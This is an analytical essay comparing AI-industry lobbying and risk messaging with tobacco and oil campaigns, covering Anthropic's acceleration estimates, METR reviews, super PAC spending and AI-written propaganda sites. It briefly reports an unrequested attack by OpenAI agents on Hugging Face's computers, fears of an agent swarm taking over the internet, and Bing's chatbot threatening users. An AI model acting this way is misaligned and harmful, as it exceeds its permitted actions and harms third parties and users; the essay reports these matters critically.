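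The survey evidence suggests he was right. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

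This is a different kind of agreement from the climate consensus. Climate scientists who say humans are warming the planet are describing something they have measured. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks it probably won't happen. The survey is also two years old, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer it. Alexander thinks the figures would be higher today, which is plausible but a guess.

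A company spokesman who says that experts disagree about catastrophe from AI is telling the truth. Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil was wrong when he claimed in 2002 that nobody had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. For AI, an investigator has to look for claims that misrepresent what researchers think, such as that no serious researcher is worried or that researchers agree disaster is coming.

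Baum's third reason may also be weakening. In 2018 researchers had nothing like superintelligence to study. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and said this had not been true even in 2023.

### Companies that warn in public

The two cases differ most obviously in what the companies say in public. In 2013 Rex Tillerson was still telling an audience that climate models were "not competent". Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their own products.

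Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and nobody had asked these to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

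His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

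Statements like Amodei's are catastrophic-risk warnings, public claims that advanced AI could cause deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Oil companies issued no comparable warnings about their own product while they were disputing the science. But a company can accept a danger and still resist the remedies. From 2005, most of ExxonMobil's advertorials accepted human-caused warming, and think tanks increasingly attacked climate policies. A company can also warn about AI in general while understating what it knows about a particular model, and outsiders can look for that gap.

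### What Anthropic published and what METR read

The best-documented gap between an AI company's public and private statements concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

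| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Research with AI's help, compared with research without it | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private version, August | The same | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from the private version | Acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment, October | How fast Anthropic's models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

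METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. So Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how uncertain the estimate was.

This example passes the tests that some of the Exxon comparisons failed, because both statements come from one company, concern the same point and date from the same month. But the gap between them is far smaller. ExxonMobil's advertorials cast doubt on a conclusion that its scientists' papers took as given, whereas Anthropic gave the public the less alarming half of an honest estimate. Amodei also spoke publicly about the acceleration a month later.

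The gap still mattered, because Anthropic's safety policy depends on such measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' work, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

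Anthropic had faced a similar problem before. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

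Outsiders can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see one analysis, based on a score that combines many benchmark tests, in which Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. Under other reasonable assumptions about the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

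Anthropic responds that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If the danger is that AI advances too quickly, there is a real safety argument for keeping those details secret. Oil companies had no equivalent argument, because publishing a temperature forecast would not have warmed the planet. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for that reason or for safety.

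Anthropic had even more power over another METR review that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing its comments. The Global Climate Coalition had comparable control over the health paper it commissioned, but METR told readers what control Anthropic had.

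Mowshowitz, a writer who expects AI to go badly, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He was surprised that the result surprised people, because insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up. This is a fair point against any suggestion that Anthropic hid the acceleration, but it defends the August wording less well, since a legislator would reasonably trust an official risk report over an employee's posts.

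### Employees' fears and three dismissals

At OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the private knowledge reaches the public through staff. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

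OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Neither response contradicts the employees. This would resemble the Exxon case if a company told the public that a model was safe while its safety staff believed the opposite, but Mills describes models that the companies have not released. Anonymous sources can also be unrepresentative, because contented employees have less reason to call a reporter. An investigator could learn more by noting the date of the report and checking what the companies say about these models if they release them.

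The dismissals at OpenAI are more troubling, and the facts are in dispute. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

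Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

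Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sound rule about confidential material and enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge how far each account is true, an outsider would need the written policy, the messages at issue and some record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who didn't work on safety. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI had not kept all of it secret.

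The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three fear that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal have discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, it will be harder to find evidence of future gaps between private knowledge and public statements. Exxon's scientists published most of what they knew, but outsiders who want to know about an unreleased AI model depend much more on what employees feel free to say.

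### The case that the warnings are the campaign

Some critics think investigators who look for doubt are looking for the wrong thing. In their view, the AI industry has learned from tobacco and does the opposite, exaggerating a distant danger to escape rules about present ones. This is close to the alternative Baum described.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts today's AI executives with the tobacco bosses at the Plaza Hotel. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He points out that in early 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. That March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. By September,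 the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising their voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. The final act also put extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models because of the "systemic risk" they pose, which is not the result you would expect from a campaign to distract legislators from regulating. Kayser-Bril has no document comparable to the tobacco memos. He thinks the executives probably never met to agree on a strategy, and just noticed that the story worked.

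Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, describes seven moves he thinks technology companies make. One is to fill the media with vague talk about the end of humanity, and another is to call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. The latter would be strong evidence of bad faith, because it can be checked as Exxon's advertorials were, by comparing a company's lobbying with its speeches. Mulgan makes the accusation about "many tech leaders", but an investigator would need to make it about a specific company and bill.

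In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argues that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" for financial gain, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a valuation of several trillion dollars. But his main example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An executive planning a share sale would be unlikely to choose that message. Stoller's objection that the companies are asking to write their own rules is stronger.

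The most careful version of the claim that AI warnings are marketing doesn't assume anyone is lying. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real and the people warning of it sincere. He argues that the warnings still advertise the product, "intentional or not", because people will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle tasks like answering emails. This may well be true, but it's hard to test, since any strong statement about AI would count as advertising. The companies' paid advertising seems to rely on other messages. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and empowerment.

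Karpf also grants that Amodei may be sincere, and asks who should control the pace. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A limit on progress could protect its lead, and in the second step of Amodei's plan, rival companies would agree on such limits. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements that restrict what they offer, and Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government help. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge about Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. (Axios reported his comment in December.)

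The November plan partly answers what Karpf and Stoller wrote in September. A company that wanted only to police itself would have little reason to propose letting the government block its training runs. The plan doesn't fully answer the charge of capture, because a large company can afford inspections that might ruin a small one. To judge that, one would have to read the bill to see which companies it covers and who appoints the evaluators.

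### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long taken the danger seriously, thinks that all of these stories are clearly false. He makes three arguments.

The first is that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. Besides the survey, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and Bengio turned to activism. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Others risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

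This shows that the industry didn't invent the worry. It doesn't show that company staff and outsiders worry equally, because the survey figures Alexander gives don't compare the two groups. It also doesn't explain why companies repeat the warning. They could have a use for a warning they didn't invent, as tobacco companies did for the evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer.

His second argument is about timing. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race, which is recognisably the plan Amodei published in 2026.

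The timing test for think tanks and their donors suggests that nobody bought Amodei's opinion. Even if he is sincere, Anthropic's warnings may still serve its interests, just as think tanks could manufacture doubt while believing what they said. But his sincerity would make the claim that executives "engineered" a panic much less likely in his case. The evidence about Amodei is little guide to other executives, whose records an investigator would have to check one by one.

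Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This has some force, because tobacco and oil companies wanted legislators to think that nothing needed doing, while a company that says its product might kill everyone gives them a reason to restrict it. The argument works better against the claim that AI companies want no regulation than against the claim that they want a particular kind, since a company might accept strict rules if it expects to survive them and expects its rivals not to.

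The distraction theory and the capture theory also lead to different predictions. If the warnings are meant to prevent laws, they should fade when a serious bill appears, but if they are meant to produce laws that favour the sponsor, they should continue while the sponsor lobbies over the details. So the companies' behaviour towards particular bills is better evidence than their speeches.

### Is a call for more evidence a delaying tactic?

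People who want to move slowly on AI regulation often ask for more evidence first. Scientists ask for more evidence every day, so the request alone doesn't show that someone is manufacturing doubt, even though tobacco companies made the same request in 1954.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that asking for more evidence before regulating can be a trap, and collects recent examples of such requests. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California bill on advanced AI on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, asking for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI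 adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Their main objection is that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to act on risks that are familiar and easy to count.

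Casper and colleagues illustrate the resemblance to earlier campaigns by printing three quotations without names and asking readers to guess the speakers. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from Lofgren's letter, and one is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The three sound alike, but whether such words are fair depends on the evidence at the time, and even Singer's were easier to defend in 1990 than later. The resemblance shows that the argument is old, but it doesn't show that Lofgren used it in bad faith. Casper and colleagues also warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations out of context.

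They make a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others. The article didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but the note didn't name the companies.

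Casper and colleagues are right that the article should have listed these ties. A legislator reading a call for caution about regulation would want to know that some signatories could lose money from regulation. But this is a milder case than Willie Soon's, because nobody has shown that a company paid for this article or saw it in advance. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other twelve signatories. As with Soon, the missing disclosure doesn't make the argument wrong.

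The article is also less demanding than the phrase "evidence-based" suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", and they also called for incident reporting, monitoring and tests in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which Bommasani and a larger group published in *Science* in 2025, says that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. This answers much of the criticism, because Casper and colleagues themselves proposed 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study AI's risks.

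What remains in dispute is how to treat a costly measure against a danger that nobody has observed. Suppose a rule costs C and lowers the probability of a disaster by p, and the disaster would do damage D. The rule is worth having if

p × D > C.

If D is very large, even a small p is enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reply in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can estimate p, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. On this view, the 10% that many researchers gave in the survey doesn't measure anything, and a government that relied on it could justify almost any restriction. Casper and colleagues would answer that a government that ignores p because it can't be measured in effect sets it to zero. Honest people can hold either position, so an investigator learns little from which one a person holds.

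A more informative test is whether people who want more evidence support the measures that would produce it. A company that calls the danger speculative and also opposes incident reporting is asking for evidence while helping to prevent its collection. Companies already hold much of the evidence, including the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena it, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

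## Documenting what AI-industry groups have done so far

Investigators have no AI counterpart to the oil industry's 1998 communications plan. The evidence about AI companies and their allies comes from election filings, journalists' investigations and the companies' own statements, and its strength varies a lot. It helps to label each claim as admitted if the people responsible confirm it, documented if filings, messages or named witnesses show it, and inferred if an investigator concluded it from other facts.

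### The fight over SB 1047

The first big fight was over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent disasters such as a cyberattack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow written safety plans and be able to shut the models down.

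OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill under their own names, which is ordinary lobbying. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Some opponents said that developers could go to prison if someone misused their models. Wiener called this false and blamed Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator for spreading it. The claim exaggerated a real criminal penalty in the bill's early text, which required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the rules. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a developer who was honestly mistaken about a model's dangers would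 not have committed it. Wiener removed the penalty that August.

Others said the bill's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. This was a fair objection to the first version, but in June 2024 Wiener limited the rule to copies under the developer's control. After that the objection was no longer accurate, although developers of open models still had reason to fear lawsuits over what other people did with their models.

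Neither claim was about whether AI is dangerous, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did dispute the danger. He wrote that such laws rested on an illusion of existential risk, that a few think tanks were promoting it, and that the great majority of researchers dismissed it as nonsense or at least premature. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or higher. LeCun had argued this way for years, so there is no reason to think Meta told him to.

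### Leading the Future and its link to OpenAI

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began work in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light regulation. It wants a single national law that would override state AI laws and rule out bills like SB 1047. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. Super PACs have to name their donors, so these gifts are documented.

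The group's total income is less clear. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cites election filings showing $125 million from the Brockmans, the investment firm and its founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the group's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But according to Koltai, the group had paid out only about $52 million by early November, including $20 million each to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. The money spent and the money left over therefore add up to about $72 million, close to the $75 million in gifts that Gage lists. The larger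 totals may include pledges that donors never paid, or money for the group's nonprofit arm.

OpenAI denies that it funds or directs the group. In a June 2026 statement, the company wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, quotes the statement and sets out the evidence against it:

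- **Brockman's reasons.** He told *WIRED* that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes them sound less personal.
- **Chris Lehane's role.** Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the need to shape policy. *WIRED* reported that he "helped set up" the group. Lehane said he was not involved in running it and had given it no feedback since it launched.
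- **A text message.** Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's nonprofit arm, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a reporter. OpenAI denied it.
- **Its reputation in Washington.** Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants".

Brockman's gift is admitted, and Lehane's part in starting the group is documented. The claim that OpenAI pays the group or gives it instructions is only an inference. Leamer ought to know who funds his organisation, but he may have written "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as many people in Washington apparently do. Still, Brockman is OpenAI's president and Lehane is its chief lobbyist, and both were there at the start, which makes it harder to believe that the company and the group are fully separate.

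*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how OpenAI employees pressured Brockman over the gift. The Brockmans had promised $50 million in all, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of September Brockman had told employees he had no plans to give the second $25 million, and called the affair "so much of a distraction".

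### Build American AI and its influencers

The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that a marketing agency working for it had offered her money to promote its message. According to Obsolete, agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An employee of the agency said the aim was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

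The offer is documented, since Lorenz received it herself and spoke to the agency. If the influencers didn't tell viewers who was paying, their videos would be astroturfing. But the message was that AI would be dangerous if China led, which is a reason to build it faster at home, not a claim that AI is safe.

Lorenz also worked with Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. They connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent imagery. It answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Sam Altman's property.

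If the same people ran both accounts, they were inventing the extremism that their allies complained about. That would be worse than anything in the influencer offers, because it would mislead readers about what the critics believe. But Obsolete doesn't explain how Lorenz and Johnston connected the accounts to Build American AI, so the link is best treated as an inference.

### The Acutus investigation, step by step

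The most detailed investigation so far, Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, examines a news website called The Wire by Acutus. It began with an emailed interview request that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, received from a "Michael Chen". The email had a loaded headline and offered only written questions and answers. Johnston found no trace of a reporter by that name at Acutus.

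He then ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% (about 65 articles) as entirely AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and only three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but mistakes would have to be very common to explain this result. If people had written all 94 articles and the program wrongly flagged one human-written article in every hundred, it would have flagged about one.

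Besides using the detector, Johnston examined the code that Acutus's website sends to every visitor's browser, and found the editors' tools in it. They included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information that the AI should use, and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also left its database of articles open. The automated reviewer had rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision overall, but someone published them anyway. The typical gap between the last correction and publication was ten seconds.

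The claim that AI wrote most of the site is well documented, since the detector results and the code are independent evidence that anyone could have checked. This matters because Johnston is not neutral. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit, and Johnston writes that an anonymous account belonging to the same political operation had targeted him personally.

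It was harder to establish who ran the site and for whom. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes is president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, and Acutus had quoted him as an expert. Several Acutus articles also favoured the interests of Novus's clients. One client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

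| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Detector results and the site's code | Documented |
| "Michael Chen" was a program | The email and the references to an AI interviewer | Inferred, strongly |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts and articles that suited the firm's clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | Documented |
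| Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future | Reports by Johnston and others | Documented |
| A Leading the Future vendor used the site | Leading the Future's reply | Admitted |
| Leading the Future ordered or knew of the articles | Articles that matched its arguments | Inferred, and denied |
| OpenAI paid for the site | Brockman's donation to the super PAC | Inferred, and the company denies funding the group |

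Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform or used it. It said "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The super PAC thereby confirmed more than Johnston had been able to prove, because its account put at most one intermediary between it and the site. But it denied the most important point, that anyone at the super PAC knew. An investigator could settle that with the vendor's contract, invoices and messages to the super PAC.

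Johnston hedged this in the article with "If I'm right" and "may be", but his headline went further, saying that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* repeated the chain of firms but called it "not a smoking gun".

Only about 15% of the articles, roughly 14, were about AI. Others promoted drug companies, cryptocurrency, property groups and Republican Senate candidates. A public relations firm with many clients would produce that mixture, so the site probably wasn't set up as an AI campaign. This makes it more plausible that a vendor used the site without asking its client, though clients usually expect to hear what their vendors are doing.

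The interviews may have done the most direct harm. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group he believed to be independent journalists.

### The influencers and fake accounts of November 2026

Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, has since reported on two larger operations. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The evidence is in the links they posted, which sent readers to the articles through an intermediate address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign. Tags on many of the links named Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for each click or sign-up. From these links, Model Republic identified at least two dozen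 campaigns about AI.

Urban Legend's involvement is well documented, but payment for any particular post is inferred from how the firm normally works. Most of its clients are unknown. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other posts promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Urban Legend declined to comment.

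The content doesn't suggest a single sponsor. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the chipmaker Nvidia should be able to sell to China. A group whose donors include OpenAI's president would have little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious line on AI. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) had already reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar objections to a bill restricting chip exports.

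The second operation involved more than 400 apparent fake accounts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces them to an Israeli influence business that says it has closed. The accounts posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. From November 2025, they sided with Nvidia on export rules in thousands of posts. They also attacked Anthropic for its views on safety and dismissed concerns about AI and calls to slow it down.

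Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify who ran them. The operators also promoted a militia in Sudan's civil war, so they probably worked for several clients. Nvidia stood to gain from the posts, but so did anyone who had invested in Nvidia or wanted to sell its chips in China.

### Money on the safety side

People who want stronger AI rules have their own political network, centred on Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has said that it gave the group $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on condition that the group would not spend it on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

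Public First Action funds three super PACs. By Koltai's figures, it had given them $24.3 million: $15.4 million to one that supports Democrats, $7.9 million to one that supports Republicans and $1 million to one that supports both. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly, by paying for staff and public education that the group would otherwise have had to fund itself. By the definition used for climate think tanks, the $24.3 million is dark money, even though the group's best-known donor identified itself publicly.

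Both networks also tailor their advertisements to the politics of their audience. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs supported Trump in some advertisements and criticised him in others. None of these advertisements mentioned AI, so voters could not tell from them why the sponsors cared.

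Fortune's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* reports a much bigger accusation by Sacks, that public distrust of AI comes from a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said it was backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both men have funded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI safety one of its priorities.

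A few wealthy donors have openly funded much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. Investigators should ask the same questions about the groups that received this money as they would about a climate think tank, including whether the groups held their views before they were funded and whether they disclose the funding. But the funding doesn't show that the donors created the public's distrust of AI, because many people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as the fear of losing their jobs or having a data centre next door.

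The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that a network around Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, has spent $5.9 billion. The foundation also funds other causes, including global health and animal welfare. If the total includes those grants, it overstates spending on AI, just as the $900 million figure overstated spending on climate denial.

Some investors go further and say that China pays local activists to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that this idea had spread among wealthy people in Silicon Valley despite a lack of evidence. There is better evidence for a different kind of Chinese interference. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that were covertly trying to manipulate the American debate on AI and technology policy. OpenAI has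 an interest in this debate, and only it can see the account records. Even if it is right, covert foreign posts don't show that the people who turn up at planning meetings are fake.

### The Bores race and the 2026 elections

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Sledge calculates that the networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on primaries across the country.

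Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, slightly more in total than Sledge's figure. Bores came second to Micah Lasher even though the side backing him spent nearly twice as much, so money alone can't explain the result. Leading the Future also gained little in policy, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The attack may still have frightened other legislators, but showing that would require interviews with them or a change in how they voted.

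| Race | Spending by groups favouring light regulation | Spending by groups favouring stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | None reported | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
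| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, Democrat, in his primary, and $600,000 against his opponent | Rutinel won |

The figures for the last three races come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The $250 million includes crypto spending, so it greatly overstates what AI groups spent. Estimates for a single race also vary. White puts AI money for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in the official filings.

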